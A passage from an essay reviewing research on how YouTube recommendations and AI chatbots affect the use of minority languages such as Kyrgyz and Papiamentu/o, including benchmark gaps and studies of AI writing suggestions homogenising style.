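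The adults mixed Kyrgyz and Russian freely, but many children spoke only Russian, even when an adult had just addressed them in Kyrgyz. Some said they were ashamed of how they spoke Kyrgyz. The grammarian Mahabat Sadyrbek, in an interview with Lemoine for the news site Novastan, describes young people in Bishkek moving easily between Kyrgyz, Russian and, increasingly, English. The children in these families were mostly younger than the people Sadyrbek describes, and many avoided Kyrgyz altogether.

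None of the 74 videos that the researchers saw children watch was in Kyrgyz. Seventy were in Russian, one was in English and three had only instrumental music. Parents reported that their children spent at least two or three hours a day online, which is probably an underestimate because many parents feel guilty about screen time. Toddlers who couldn't yet talk helped choose videos by pointing at the pictures. Older children sang and quoted lines from a Russian fan-made video called *Girl Wednesday*.

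Parents tried to resist, without much success. Some hid phones on top of refrigerators and wardrobes. One family blocked popular Russian bloggers, hoping to get more Kyrgyz videos, but the children ended up watching almost entirely in English. WIRED's *This Indigenous Language Survived Russian Occupation. Can It Survive YouTube?* describes a mother who paid her internet bill a day late every month to give the house one day without YouTube.

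### How the audit worked

To find out what YouTube would offer a Kyrgyz child, Escher and colleagues used sock puppets, programs that operate a web browser as a person would. Each opened YouTube from a computer in Kyrgyzstan, with the browser's preferred language set to Kyrgyz. The team used each sock puppet only once so that its history could not affect the next run.

In the first experiment, 232 sock puppets in Bishkek and 232 in Kochkor opened the YouTube homepage and recorded the first six videos. Kochkor is a village about 200 kilometres away, in the Naryn region, where the census counted 99.2% of people as ethnic Kyrgyz and 0.06% as native speakers of Russian. These visits show what YouTube recommends based only on a visitor's location and browser settings.

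The second experiment tested searches. The team used Google Trends to collect 144 terms that were popular on YouTube in Kyrgyzstan in May 2023, of which 59 reflected children's interests and 85 reflected adults'. During fieldwork, they had already observed 35 of the 59 children's searches, either directly or in device histories. They searched for each term in three versions (as people had typed it, in Russian, and in Kyrgyz) and recorded the top ten results for each of the 432 searches.

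In the third experiment, each sock puppet first built up a viewing history by watching ten videos, for about five minutes each, that suited a Kyrgyz-speaking child, a Russian-speaking child, a Kyrgyz-speaking adult or a Russian-speaking adult. It then took eight steps through the site, at each step either following a recommendation at random or returning to the homepage. The team ran each of the four personas between 41 and 47 times. In a variation, a sock puppet watched an adult's ten videos, paused for five minutes and then watched a child's ten, as if a parent had handed a phone to a child.

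The experiments produced 26,016 recommendations, covering 10,741 different videos. Students in Bishkek labelled the languages in every video by hand. Two students labelled each video independently, with agreement of 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and a third settled disagreements. The team considered using software, but no publicly available model could transcribe spoken Kyrgyz at the time. The labels covered written as well as spoken language, which led to some disputes, such as whether a *Tom and Jerry* cartoon counts as English because of its title card.

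### Which languages YouTube recommended

Escher and colleagues compare languages mainly by odds ratios. The odds of seeing a language are the probability that a recommended video contains it, divided by the probability that it doesn't. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference between two languages. An odds ratio of 4.81 in favour of Russian means that if 20% of recommended videos contained Kyrgyz, about 55% would contain Russian.

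| Simulated activity | Languages recommended |
|---|---|
| New user in Bishkek | Russian and Kyrgyz equally common (odds ratio 1.00), and each ahead of English (1.91) |
| New user in Kochkor | Russian slightly ahead of Kyrgyz (1.15) |
| Children's searches as people typed them | Mostly Russian |
| Adults' searches as people typed them | A mixture, with Central Asian languages in most results |
| Searches in words found only in Russian | Russian most common |
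| Searches in words found only in Kyrgyz | Kyrgyz most common |
| Searches in words spelled alike in both | Russian well ahead of Kyrgyz (4.81) |
| Browsing after Russian children's videos | Russian most common at all eight steps |
| Browsing after Kyrgyz adults' videos | Kyrgyz most common at all eight steps |
| Browsing after Kyrgyz children's videos | Kyrgyz most common at first, but by the eighth step behind English (1.75) and videos without words (1.60) |
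| The same, after a Kyrgyz-speaking adult used the device | Kyrgyz ahead of Russian and English at all eight steps |

A new user in Kochkor got roughly the same mixture of languages as one in Bishkek, with no detectable difference in either language's share. Russian's small lead in Kochkor fell just short of statistical significance. The audit didn't check whether YouTube can distinguish a village from the capital, and YouTube may treat the country as a single place. Either way, a child in Kochkor sees far more Russian on a new phone than in the street.

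The search results are harder to interpret. When the team searched for every term in both languages, the odds of a Russian result were about one and a half times as high for children's terms as for adults', and the odds of a Kyrgyz result were only about an eighth as high. Escher and colleagues think this supports parents' suspicion that their children see more Russian than they do. But the children's and adults' terms cover different subjects. The children's include "Russian fairy tales" and several versions of *Masha and the Bear*, a Russian cartoon, while the adults' include "Kyrgyz film" and "songs in Kyrgyz". Someone who searches for Russian fairy tales will probably find Russian videos whichever language they type in. Much of the difference may therefore come from what children like rather than how YouTube treats them.

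Searches for words that Russian and Kyrgyz spell alike, such as "Minecraft" and "Harry Potter", are better evidence that YouTube defaults to Russian. These words don't indicate which language a child wants, and YouTube returned mostly Russian results for them.

Most surprisingly, a sock puppet that had just watched ten Kyrgyz children's videos received fewer Kyrgyz recommendations while browsing than a new user with no history. Random clicking may account for some of this, because each click on an English or wordless video can lead YouTube to recommend more of them, and a real child who wanted Kyrgyz would choose differently. But the simulated Kyrgyz-speaking adults also clicked at random, and their browsing stayed in Kyrgyz throughout, so the content YouTube offers around children's videos must matter too.

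Escher and colleagues conclude that children will meet more Russian than Kyrgyz even after they show a strong preference for Kyrgyz. Their browsing results support a narrower claim, that YouTube failed to keep the simulated children in Kyrgyz-language content. After Kyrgyz cartoons, the categories the researchers report as overtaking Kyrgyz were English and wordless videos, not Russian, and some of that English may have been only on-screen text. The audit also found two ways of using YouTube in Kyrgyz that work fairly well, although WIRED reports that Escher told an audience at Berkeley, "There is no good way to be a Kyrgyz-speaking kid on YouTube."

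One way for a child to see more Kyrgyz videos is to share a device with an adult who watches them. When a child's session followed such an adult's, the child saw more Kyrgyz, even if the child's own ten videos were in Russian. Many of the videos that YouTube recommended most often on these shared devices were Kyrgyz films, though, which may not hold a small child's attention. A parent can also translate the child's request into Kyrgyz before typing it, but this doesn't help with words like "Minecraft". Escher and colleagues also suggest playlists of Kyrgyz videos, which would bypass the recommendations, and a YouTube setting that filters videos by language. All of these except the filter require an adult to be around, and by 2022 as much as a fifth of the population was working abroad.

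### Whether the recommendations change how children speak

The audit recorded what YouTube offers but collected no data on children's speech. The claim that recommendations are changing the language children use depends on the fieldwork and on what parents and teachers told the researchers. Those accounts deserve attention, but parents who worry about their children's Kyrgyz may blame YouTube more readily than their own habits.

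McDermott, who also co-wrote the audit, described those habits in her earlier thesis. In the summer of 2018 she lived with a Bishkek couple, Astra and Nurbek, and their three children. Both parents came from Naryn, the region around Kochkor. They spoke Kyrgyz to each other but mostly Russian to the children. According to Astra, their eldest daughter spoke only Kyrgyz until she went to a Russian kindergarten at three. Then the girl fell ill and spent a month at home watching Russian cartoons on television. Afterward, she covered her ears when her parents spoke Kyrgyz and told them to say it in Russian. Astra gave way, telling her daughter that she spoke to everybody in the language they knew best. She planned to send the girl to a Russian school so that she would not fall behind.

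By the time McDermott made her recordings, Astra used Kyrgyz with the children mainly to scold them. She used Russian when she explained things or let them argue with her. Giving orders was almost the last use of Kyrgyz in this family, whereas in Gapun, the Papua New Guinean village, the new language had entered the home through orders. In her thesis, McDermott attributes part of the shift to new ideas about raising children, in which a good mother adapts to her child instead of expecting obedience.

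Television, kindergarten and the parents' own choices all appear in this story, and nobody could separate their effects in one family. But the story suggests that cartoons might only need to lead a bilingual child to prefer Russian, because parents who then switched to Russian for the child would complete the shift away from Kyrgyz. If so, an algorithm that slightly favoured Russian videos could matter more than the hours of viewing suggest, but parents could also stop the shift by continuing to speak Kyrgyz. The story also shows that Russian cartoons could worry a Kyrgyz mother even when no algorithm had recommended them.

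The children's own Russian is a better clue. It sounded closer to Moscow Russian than their parents' did, and they used phrases from their favourite bloggers. They had clearly picked up some of their speech from videos, although teachers and television may account for part of the accent. But this is evidence about which kind of Russian they speak, and it can't show that they would have spoken Kyrgyz without YouTube.

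Stories of village children who suddenly began to speak Russian could be more informative, since hardly anyone around them uses it, but so far they are anecdotes told to researchers in the capital. Someone would need to record such children and find out what they watch. A stronger test would be to ask a random half of a group of families to share devices or use Kyrgyz playlists for a year, and then compare how much Kyrgyz the children in each half speak.

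Children's language preferences also influence what YouTube recommends. About 71% of the children's search terms were originally typed in Russian, compared with 31% of the adults'. If a child already prefers Russian, they search and watch videos in Russian, and YouTube recommends more Russian videos. The audit can show that YouTube reinforces this preference but not how much of it YouTube created.

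### Are there simply more Russian videos?

Escher and colleagues argue that YouTube already has many children's videos in Kyrgyz. This is their first reply to a sceptic who might say that YouTube recommends Russian because it has more good children's videos in Russian. Two channels alone, one from the state and one from UNICEF, have over 1,300 hours of children's programmes, enough for an hour a day for more than three years. Such institutional channels supplied only 20% of the Kyrgyz children's videos that the audit collected. D Billions, a group from Bishkek whose main channel was among the most viewed in the world in 2024, has over 600 videos on a separate Kyrgyz channel. So YouTube could fill a child's day with Kyrgyz videos if it ranked them higher.

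Escher and colleagues also argue that if supply drove the recommendations, most of them would be in English, the most common language of uploads. This only rules out the possibility that YouTube recommends videos in proportion to each language's share of uploads worldwide. A recommender also takes account of what people watch, and far more people in Kyrgyzstan understand Russian than English. Local children already watch Russian cartoons, and a large supply of them would produce much the same results as the audit found. English also overtook Kyrgyz in the browsing test after Kyrgyz cartoons, roughly as the supply explanation predicts. Escher and colleagues themselves include the proportion of videos in each language, and their popularity, among possible mechanisms. They add that a technical explanation would not justify the outcome. That is fair, but the explanation affects which remedy is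 likely to work.

The Kyrgyz government is mostly trying to increase the supply of Kyrgyz-language content. *Мамлекеттик тилди өнүктүрүүдө жаңы кадам* (2026), from the state news agency Kabar, reports that the language programme for 2026 to 2028 has three times the money of its predecessor, including 35 million som for cartoons. The head of the language commission hopes this will pay for five or six full-length ones. If YouTube's ranking is the main problem, new cartoons there may go unseen like the existing ones. The Nurkids platform, which launched in August with Kyrgyz videos for children, avoids that risk by operating outside YouTube, but it still has to compete with YouTube for children's attention. It became available on smartphones in November as an online cinema in a mobile operator's app, according to Kabar's *Beeline NURKIDS* (2026).

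Results from one former colony may not hold in another. The team expected the same audit in Algeria to show YouTube favouring French, but it most often recommended recitations of the Quran. In Kazakhstan, which borders Kyrgyzstan, The Times of Central Asia reports that social media is giving Kazakh new everyday uses. Teenagers follow grammar meme pages on Instagram and discover on Threads that hundreds of others also feel shy about speaking Kazakh. These teenagers can read, write and look for each other, whereas a toddler pointing at pictures depends much more on what the system recommends.

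### From recommendations to assistants

AI has also spread quickly in Kyrgyzstan. In *Жаш-кары үйрөнгөн жасалма интеллект*, Жеңишов (2026) writes that people there now use it for tasks such as preparing information, creating content and automating business. The audit is only a partial guide to how these tools might affect the Kyrgyz language.

AI assistants could also default to Russian. People in Kyrgyzstan often type Kyrgyz with Russian letters because standard keyboards make the extra Kyrgyz letters harder to reach, so an assistant might treat a short request as Russian, much as YouTube's search does with "Minecraft". A longer request would usually make the language clear, and the user can ask for an answer in Kyrgyz, which is the kind of control that parents want from YouTube. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations might also keep using the language of whoever used the device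 before, which could favor either Kyrgyz or Russian. Both YouTube and AI assistants could also add to the prestige of Russian among children.

The drift the audit found during browsing has no close parallel in ordinary chat. YouTube chooses the next video and can play it automatically, so a child may move from Kyrgyz to English without asking for anything. An assistant normally responds to requests, and someone who writes in Kyrgyz can continue in Kyrgyz. YouTube had plenty of Kyrgyz videos by competent speakers but ranked them too low, whereas an assistant can produce Kyrgyz on any subject but may do so badly.

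Unlike cartoons, a voice assistant requires children to speak. If it worked well only in Russian, a child too young to type would have to speak Russian to use it, which could harm the child's Kyrgyz more than watching Russian cartoons. An assistant that worked well in Kyrgyz would give the child practice in speaking the language.

Watching videos also adds almost nothing to the text language models learn from. Creators who attract few viewers may stop making Kyrgyz videos, which would eventually reduce the recorded speech available for training, but this effect is slow and indirect. By contrast, when people write with an assistant, their choice of language directly determines the language of the resulting text.

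## Which language people use with chatbots

Most chatbots reply in whatever language the user writes in, so a bilingual person chooses a language with every message. The largest study of these choices, *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026), uses Microsoft data on conversations with Bing Copilot, a free chatbot, between April and September 2024. Daepp and Slaughter sampled up to 250 users per country and up to 20 conversations per user. They excluded anyone with fewer than five conversations to focus on people who found the tool useful enough to come back. The final sample had 54,841 users and 686,722 conversations from 227 countries and territories.

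### English in Copilot conversations

For each country, Daepp and Slaughter compared the share of Copilot users who wrote mainly in English with the estimated share of the population that knows English. The share of users was generally lower than the share of the population in Europe and the Americas, and higher in Africa, Asia and Oceania. The estimates of English knowledge are rough, but Daepp and Slaughter used the higher of two published figures for each country, which makes them less likely to find more English use than expected where there is none.

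However, the people who used a chatbot regularly in 2024 were not typical of their countries. In Tanzania, for instance, they were probably students and office workers, who are much more likely than other Tanzanians to know English and use it every day. Copilot users could therefore use more English than the national average even if none of them had changed languages because of Copilot.

Daepp and Slaughter also examined whether people avoid languages that models handle badly. They compared how often users wrote in each language with its score on MMLU-ProX, a set of difficult exam questions in 29 languages. Each score was the average accuracy of 15 models. Languages that scored below about 65 typically appeared less than a hundredth as often as English, and even Arabic did. Above 65, use generally rose with the score. The languages of Europe and the Americas scored 64.6 on average, those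 of Asia and Oceania 58.1, and the five African languages only 41.3. African languages were almost absent from the conversations.

A score of 65 may not be the point at which a chatbot becomes useful. Languages with high scores also tend to have more text online and more schools and offices that work in them, so people have other reasons to type in them. The sampling may also exaggerate the jump. The sample includes at most 250 users per country, so a language spoken mainly in one country would make up less than 0.5% of it even if everyone there used that language. If half of all users wrote in English, that language would appear less than a hundredth as often as English, however good the models were. Spanish, French and Portuguese score well and are also spoken in many countries, so the cap affects them less. But the cap can't explain the result for Arabic, which is an official language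 in more than twenty countries.

### Countries where fewer people use AI

Some people may not use an assistant that works badly in their language. In *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025) used Microsoft's estimates of AI use among working-age people in 147 countries and classified each country by its dominant national language. In 2025, 9.9% of working-age people used AI in countries where that language was low-resource, compared with 21.3% elsewhere.

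Many of those countries are also poor, so Misra and colleagues adjusted for income, electricity, internet access and the age of the population. A gap of 2.1 percentage points remained. Their model predicts that 12.1% of people in these countries would use AI if language were not an obstacle, but only 10.0% did. They call this a shortfall of about 20%, because 2.1 is 21% of the actual rate, but it is 17% of the predicted rate.

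The 21% estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 38%. Two of the four statistical methods that Misra and colleagues tried gave intervals that just include zero. Few countries with high-resource languages resemble those with low-resource languages in income and infrastructure, so after weighting, the comparison group had an effective size of only about 21 countries. Assigning each country a single language is also crude. Cameroon and Chad count as high-resource, presumably because of French, while Côte d'Ivoire counts as low-resource although French is its official language too. When Misra and colleagues classified countries in other ways, they found similar or larger gaps. They found no clear change in the gap from 2024 to 2025.

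Low adoption affects a language differently from switching to English. A Kinyarwanda speaker who never uses a chatbot misses any benefits it could offer but keeps writing in Kinyarwanda. If poor performance in their language mostly keeps people away from AI, AI will displace less of that language than the Copilot data might suggest, at least until the models improve or employers require people to use them.

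### Four languages in Curaçao and Aruba

Studies of whole countries can't show how one person's language use changes with the situation. *Beyond Bilingual* (Bush, Minnaar and colleagues, 2026) studied university students on the Caribbean islands of Curaçao and Aruba, where most people use Dutch, English, Spanish and a local creole. The creole, called Papiamentu in Curaçao and Papiamento in Aruba, is spelled differently on each island. It has roughly 250,000 to 350,000 speakers and little digital text.

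Most of the 42 students said their main language was Papiamentu/o with family (73.8%) and friends (83.3%), Dutch for university (59.5%), and English with AI (66.7%). English was not the most common answer for any other setting.

Each student then had two five-minute conversations with a chatbot, the first about university life and the second about local food and traditions. Before collecting data, Bush and colleagues registered their predictions that students would use more Dutch and English in the first and more Papiamentu/o and Spanish in the second. Eighteen students talked to GPT-5.5 and 24 to Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The researchers told the students they could write in any language and instructed the models to reply in the language of the latest message.

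English was the most common language in both conversations. The students used more Papiamentu/o and Spanish when discussing food and traditions, but the evidence that this was more than chance is weak. The last column below gives p-values after Holm's correction, which sets a stricter standard when researchers test several differences at once. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

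| Students | Languages | University conversation | Culture conversation | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 42 | Dutch and English | 78.1% | 67.4% | 0.056 |
| All 42 | Papiamentu/o and Spanish | 14.9% | 23.6% | 0.081 |
| 18 with GPT-5.5 | Dutch and English | 91.9% | 71.9% | 0.043 |
| 18 with GPT-5.5 | Papiamentu/o and Spanish | 2.8% | 22.4% | 0.043 |
| 24 with Llama 4 | Dutch and English | 67.7% | 64.0% | 1.000 |
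| 24 with Llama 4 | Papiamentu/o and Spanish | 23.9% | 24.5% | 1.000 |

The models may not have caused the difference between the Llama and GPT groups. Bush and colleagues gave each student whichever model was available at that session rather than assigning models at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. In the first conversation, the Llama group already used a fair amount of Papiamentu/o and Spanish, while the GPT group used almost none.

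All the students also had the conversations in the same order. By the second one, they had had five minutes to discover that the chatbot would switch languages when they did, which could have encouraged them to use more Papiamentu/o whatever the subject. Both conversations opened with a message in English, and people tend to answer in the language they are addressed in, so the students probably used more English than they would have on their own. The survey figure of 66.7% is less affected by this because it concerns their use of AI in general, although they answered the survey after both conversations.

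Bush and colleagues also expected students to feel more comfortable switching languages with a person than with a chatbot. On a scale from 1 to 5, students gave an average of 2.93 to the statement that they were more comfortable switching with a chatbot, which is indistinguishable from the neutral 3. The statement that they were more comfortable switching with a person averaged 3.33. Students who agreed with one statement should have disagreed with the other, but their answers to the two were almost unrelated (correlation −0.15). These answers are therefore too unreliable to show that students feel equally comfortable with both.

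Twenty-two of the 64 people who started the study did not finish it, and those who did were students, most of whom used AI daily or weekly. A comparison group of 20 international students at an English-language medical school in Curaçao showed a similar pattern, writing 99.0% of their messages about university in English and 87.1% of those about culture, a significant difference (corrected p = 0.004). Their other messages were in languages including Urdu, Punjabi and Spanish. These students also discussed the topics in a fixed order, so their result doesn't show that the topic caused the difference either.

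### Why people choose English

The Curaçao and Aruba results make it unlikely that early adoption fully explains why people use English with chatbots. In the Copilot data, English may be common because the first users in poorer countries already used it a lot. But most of the Caribbean students speak Papiamentu/o with their friends, and most of the same students prefer English with AI. The difference must come from something about the chatbot or what they use it for.

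People may avoid using some languages with chatbots because the chatbots handle them poorly. Bush and colleagues cite earlier research in which multilingual people avoided languages they did not expect a system to understand. In their own study, students who were more familiar with AI switched languages less often, perhaps because they had learned that English works better. But these students may also have used AI more for coursework. The researchers did not ask students for their reasons or measure how good the chatbots' Papiamentu/o was.

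Habit could produce the same pattern. In the Copilot data, schooling was the most common purpose in most countries, especially poorer ones. In many African and Asian countries, pupils study in English from secondary school onwards. A Ghanaian student pasting an exam question into Copilot would probably paste it in English even if the model's Twi were perfect.

Italy is a useful comparison because models handle Italian very well. According to *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), 95% of Italian chatbot users write to them in Italian and 52% also use English. Among graduates, 56.5% use English, compared with 38.2% of other users. People often said they used English for work and Italian for personal matters, and some thought English gave more reliable answers, particularly for generating images. So people use English even without a large performance gap. Believing that English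 works better may be enough, and that belief could outlast the gap. But nearly everyone also used Italian, which suggests that people don't abandon a language that works well.

Even in an English-speaking country, a large share of chatbot conversations can be in other languages. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), 60.7% of conversations are in English and the rest are in 64 other languages, including Persian, Chinese and Yoruba. These users may not be typical. Just over a fifth of Australians reported using another language at home in the 2021 census, so people who speak other languages were either more likely to be in the sample or used ChatGPT much more than other Australians.

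A disappointing chatbot could also reduce people's use of AI in every language. To study this, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (*Mind the Gap!*, 2025) paid 32 bilingual writers to each write two advertisements for the World Wildlife Fund, one in English and one in Spanish. The writers had help from a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which was better at following instructions and writing persuasively in English than in Spanish. Half started with English and half with Spanish.

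The writers who began with English asked the model to draft text 28 times for their English advertisements. Those who worked in Spanish first asked only 10 times, although the English model was the same, and their finished texts resembled its suggestions less closely. Biswas and colleagues conclude that these writers judged the English assistant by their experience with the Spanish one.

The evidence is suggestive at best. The group that started in English used the drafting feature more in both languages, but each group had only 16 people, so a few writers who happened to like AI could explain the difference. The writers also couldn't choose which language to use, so the experiment can't show whether a bad assistant would make them switch languages. But if the effect is real, someone whose chatbot writes clumsy Papiamentu might also rely on it less in English, which would limit how much writing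 moves to English.

Poor performance is probably enough to explain why speakers of languages that models could barely write in 2024 used another language with chatbots, since they had little choice. Habit and reputation matter more for languages such as Italian. Papiamentu/o falls somewhere in between, and because the opening message was in English, it is impossible to say how much each factor contributed.

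### The performance gap in late 2026

The best models now answer exam questions almost as well in Swahili and Yoruba as in English. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives each Claude model's results on Global-MMLU, a multilingual test of general knowledge, as a percentage of the model's own English score. Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model, reaches 99.2% in Swahili and 98.5% in Yoruba. Claude Haiku 5.5, the weakest of the four models listed, reaches 94.0% and 87.0%. In an earlier version, the highest scores were 89.5% for Swahili and 78.9% for Yoruba, and one model scored only 46.1% in Yoruba. The two versions use different translations of the questions, so their scores are not exactly comparable, but the improvement is too large for the translations to be the main reason.

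In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) found similar progress across 20 models, most of them Google's own. They put each question to a model ten times in English and ten times in other languages, then estimated how much of its success in English carried over. A score of 1 means the model does equally well in both. On a short form of MMLU-ProX, the test behind the figure of 65, the median rose from 0.75 for older models to 0.93 for newer ones, and on school mathematics it rose from 0.90 to 0.97. Some newer models may have been trained on the questions, which would make the progress look greater than it was.

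There was no such improvement on questions about facts that Wikipedia covers in only one language. Bajpai and colleagues point out that this matters less when a chatbot can search the web. Still, a chatbot may give a fact when asked in one language but not in another, and users who notice this have a reason to switch languages.

The gap is much wider when models have to write. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) describes a test in which models translate texts through a sequence of languages and back. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored 93.0 for sequences of high-resource languages and 79.4 for low-resource ones. The next best scored 64.4 on the low-resource sequences. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, fell from 79.0 to 27.8.

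*M-GATE*, which also uses round-trip translation, finds that quality correlates strongly (0.86) with the amount of text in each language on the web, though the penalty for low-resource languages is shrinking with each generation of models. It also tests whether models can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best model scored only 0.36 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models mostly erred by accepting ungrammatical sentences, including Finnish ones with mistakes a child would notice. Linguists had picked the sentences that current models found hardest, so the results exaggerate how often models would miss errors in ordinary text. Still, they mean that a learner can't rely on a chatbot to correct their grammar.

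A Yoruba speaker can now ask a leading model a chemistry question in Yoruba and expect the right answer, but the model may still write a better letter in English. The gap in both tasks is larger for people using cheaper or older models. Exam scores leave out most of the world's languages, including Papiamentu/o, for which the gap is probably larger than for Yoruba.

Nobody has yet shown that people's choice of language has changed in response to these improvements. Daepp and Slaughter's data end in September 2024, and no one has repeated the analysis. The students in Curaçao and Aruba still preferred English in the spring of 2026, but there are no earlier figures to compare them with. If 65 were a real threshold, chatbot use in Swahili and Yoruba should have grown a lot since 2024, because the best models would now probably score well above it in both. Anyone with access to recent chatbot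 logs could check this.

There is more evidence that better language support attracts new users. South Korea had the fastest growth in AI use of any country in the second half of 2025, reaching 30.7% of the population. The Decoder's *UAE leads with 64% AI adoption rate*, which reports on Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026), lists improved Korean among the causes, along with a new national AI law and a craze for Studio Ghibli-style images. Their effects are hard to separate because they happened close together. Digital Today reports that Microsoft again named local-language support as a driver of adoption in early 2026. Yet the gap between richer and poorer regions widened, with adoption at 27.5% in richer regions and 15.4% in poorer ones. None of these figures show which language the new users write in.

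### How to separate the causes

Daepp and Slaughter suggest treating the release of a better model as a natural experiment. A company could take people who were already using its chatbot and compare those whose language the new model handles much better with those whose language it handles about as well as before. Following the same people would prevent new kinds of users from distorting the result. If poor performance had kept the first group from using their own language, they should use it more after the release, and not just for schoolwork. But the company couldn't tell from its logs which languages a person knows, or what they would have written without a chatbot.

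An experiment could test whether an AI assistant's quality and opening language affect which language people write in. Chang proposed randomly giving Hakka speakers a weaker or a stronger system, and the same design could work for Papiamentu/o with a few additions. Researchers would recruit bilingual adults from the whole population, including people who have never used AI, and give them everyday writing tasks for several months, with topics in random order. One group would have no assistant, another an assistant with weak Papiamentu/o, and a third an assistant with strong Papiamentu/o. Half the people in each assistant group would get an opening message in English and half in Papiamentu/o. The researchers would record the language of each finished text.

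Suppose people wrote 40% of their texts in Papiamentu/o without an assistant, 25% with the weak one and 38% with the strong one. Poor quality would then account for 13 of the 15 points lost with the weak assistant, and the presence of an assistant for the other 2. If the share fell to 25% with both assistants, quality would not be the problem, and the effect of the opening message would show how easily people could change their habit. Comparing new users with regular ones would show whether early adopters are unusual. Each group would need about 200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 13-point difference from one text per person, far more than the 42 in the Caribbean study.

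The group without an assistant is the most important addition, because it shows how much people would have written in Papiamentu/o anyway.

### Why this is not yet language shift

In Curaçao and Aruba, English may be displacing Dutch more than Papiamentu/o. Dutch is the students' main language for university, and they would otherwise have taken many of their chatbot questions to a Dutch textbook or a Dutch-speaking lecturer. Papiamentu is still the main language in 78.8% of homes in Curaçao, according to the 2023 census figures that Bush and colleagues cite. The students' answers also show that the language is strong among family and friends.

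Talking to a chatbot in English adds one more conversation partner with whom people use English, which is not in itself language shift. But it could be an early step toward shift if it led people to use English with each other, since in Oberwart, German spread from one kind of conversation partner to the next.

Researchers could look for language shift by asking the same students every few years which language they use with friends, with partners and eventually with their children. A fall in Papiamentu/o among friends would be a much stronger warning than any amount of English in chatbot logs. It would also matter if students began drafting messages to friends in English because the assistant wrote better in English, since they now use Papiamentu/o with those friends.

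## Indian writers using AI suggestions in English

AI could also make people's writing more alike even if no one switches languages. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) tested this with 60 Indians and 58 Americans, all writing in English. The participants came from Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and had always lived in the country where they were born.

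Each participant wrote at least 50 words on a favourite food, a favourite public figure and a favourite festival or holiday, as well as an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to receive suggestions from GPT-4o, then OpenAI's latest model. When they paused, up to ten grey words appeared after the cursor, and they could press Tab to accept them or keep typing. The other 24 Indians and 29 Americans wrote without suggestions. Nobody had told GPT-4o to favour Western culture, but its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

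### How the essays became more alike

An assistant might affect people's writing style, the cultural content of their texts (such as foods and rituals) or the values they express. Agarwal and colleagues measured the first two. They converted each essay into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and used these to score how similar two essays were, with a maximum of 1. Indian and American essays on the same topic scored 0.48 on average without AI and 0.54 with it. Essays by people from the same country were also more alike with AI.

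The researchers compared essays written with AI in each country to essays written without it in the other, to see whose writing moved toward whose. Indians who used AI wrote more like unaided Americans, by 0.22 standard deviations, and Americans who used AI wrote more like unaided Indians, by 0.12. Both effects are small, and the second suggests that GPT-4o was partly moving both groups' writing toward the same generic text. The model supplied 53% of the text in the Indians' essays and 42% in the Americans', which may explain some of the difference between the two effects. The significance tests overstate the certainty of these results because they treat thousands of pairs of essays as independent evidence, when all the essays come from 118 people.

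Agarwal and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell whether an Indian or an American had written an essay. The classifiers were right 90.6% of the time for unaided essays and 83.5% for those written with AI. For the emails alone, which weren't about food, festivals or celebrities, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60.0%. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time. So the suggestions removed most of the wording that revealed the writer's country in routine emails. Better grammar doesn't seem to be the reason, since errors fell no more in Indian essays than in American ones. But only 65 emails were written with AI, so the 60% is a rough figure.

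The evidence on cultural content is weaker. One Indian who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, lighting earthen lamps and honouring cows. Another, who had AI suggestions, wrote about sweets, gifts and joyful family gatherings, but also mentioned lamps and fireworks. An essay on biryani written without AI mentioned nutmeg, lemon pickle and the Malabar style of cooking, while one written with AI praised the dish's "rich flavors and spices". The researchers chose these pairs as illustrations and don't report how often such details disappeared.

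They did count what people chose to write about. No Indian in the unaided group chose sushi, but three in the AI group did. If three of the 60 Indian participants had already liked sushi best, all three would have landed in the larger AI group by chance about one time in five. Christmas was about equally common in both groups (12.5% without AI, 13.9% with it). Indian public figures appeared in 54% of the unaided essays and 44% of the AI-assisted ones, but with so few people that difference could also be due to chance. No Indian participant ended up writing about the first celebrity GPT-4o suggested.

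### Who gained from the suggestions

In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, AI suggestions cut the time Indians took per task from 278 seconds to 180 (about 35%) and the time Americans took from 232 to 161 (about 30%). These savings did not differ significantly. The researchers conclude that AI helped the Americans more, but Americans gained more only when writing speed was divided by the number of suggestions a person had accepted, and Indians had accepted more of them. This result may mean the suggestions suited Indians less well, but total time matters more to someone trying to finish an email.

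Indians changed or deleted a suggestion in 63.5% of tasks and Americans in 59.4%. The researchers also take this as evidence that Indians had to correct the model more often, but the margin of error on each figure is about as large as the gap between them. The experiment is better evidence that people writing in a second language benefit from the suggestions than that they are treated unequally.

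### Email drafts from newer models

GPT-4o is now old, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a newer model. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) came closest in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*. They asked 86 Japanese and 89 American employees to write three emails to a supervisor in their own languages, requesting a favour, disagreeing and refusing a task. Everyone wrote the first email alone. For the other two, they could click a button for a draft, which was direct for one email and indirect and apologetic for the other. The researchers had prepared the drafts with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

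Sakai and colleagues then counted signs of indirectness and politeness, such as apologies and hedges, per 100 words. Without AI, Japanese participants' emails had more of them than Americans' emails. The direct draft cut the count in Japanese participants' emails by 3.7, and the indirect draft raised it in Americans' emails by 4.9. Drafts that suited the writer's own culture changed the count by only 0.2 for the Japanese and 0.5 for the Americans.

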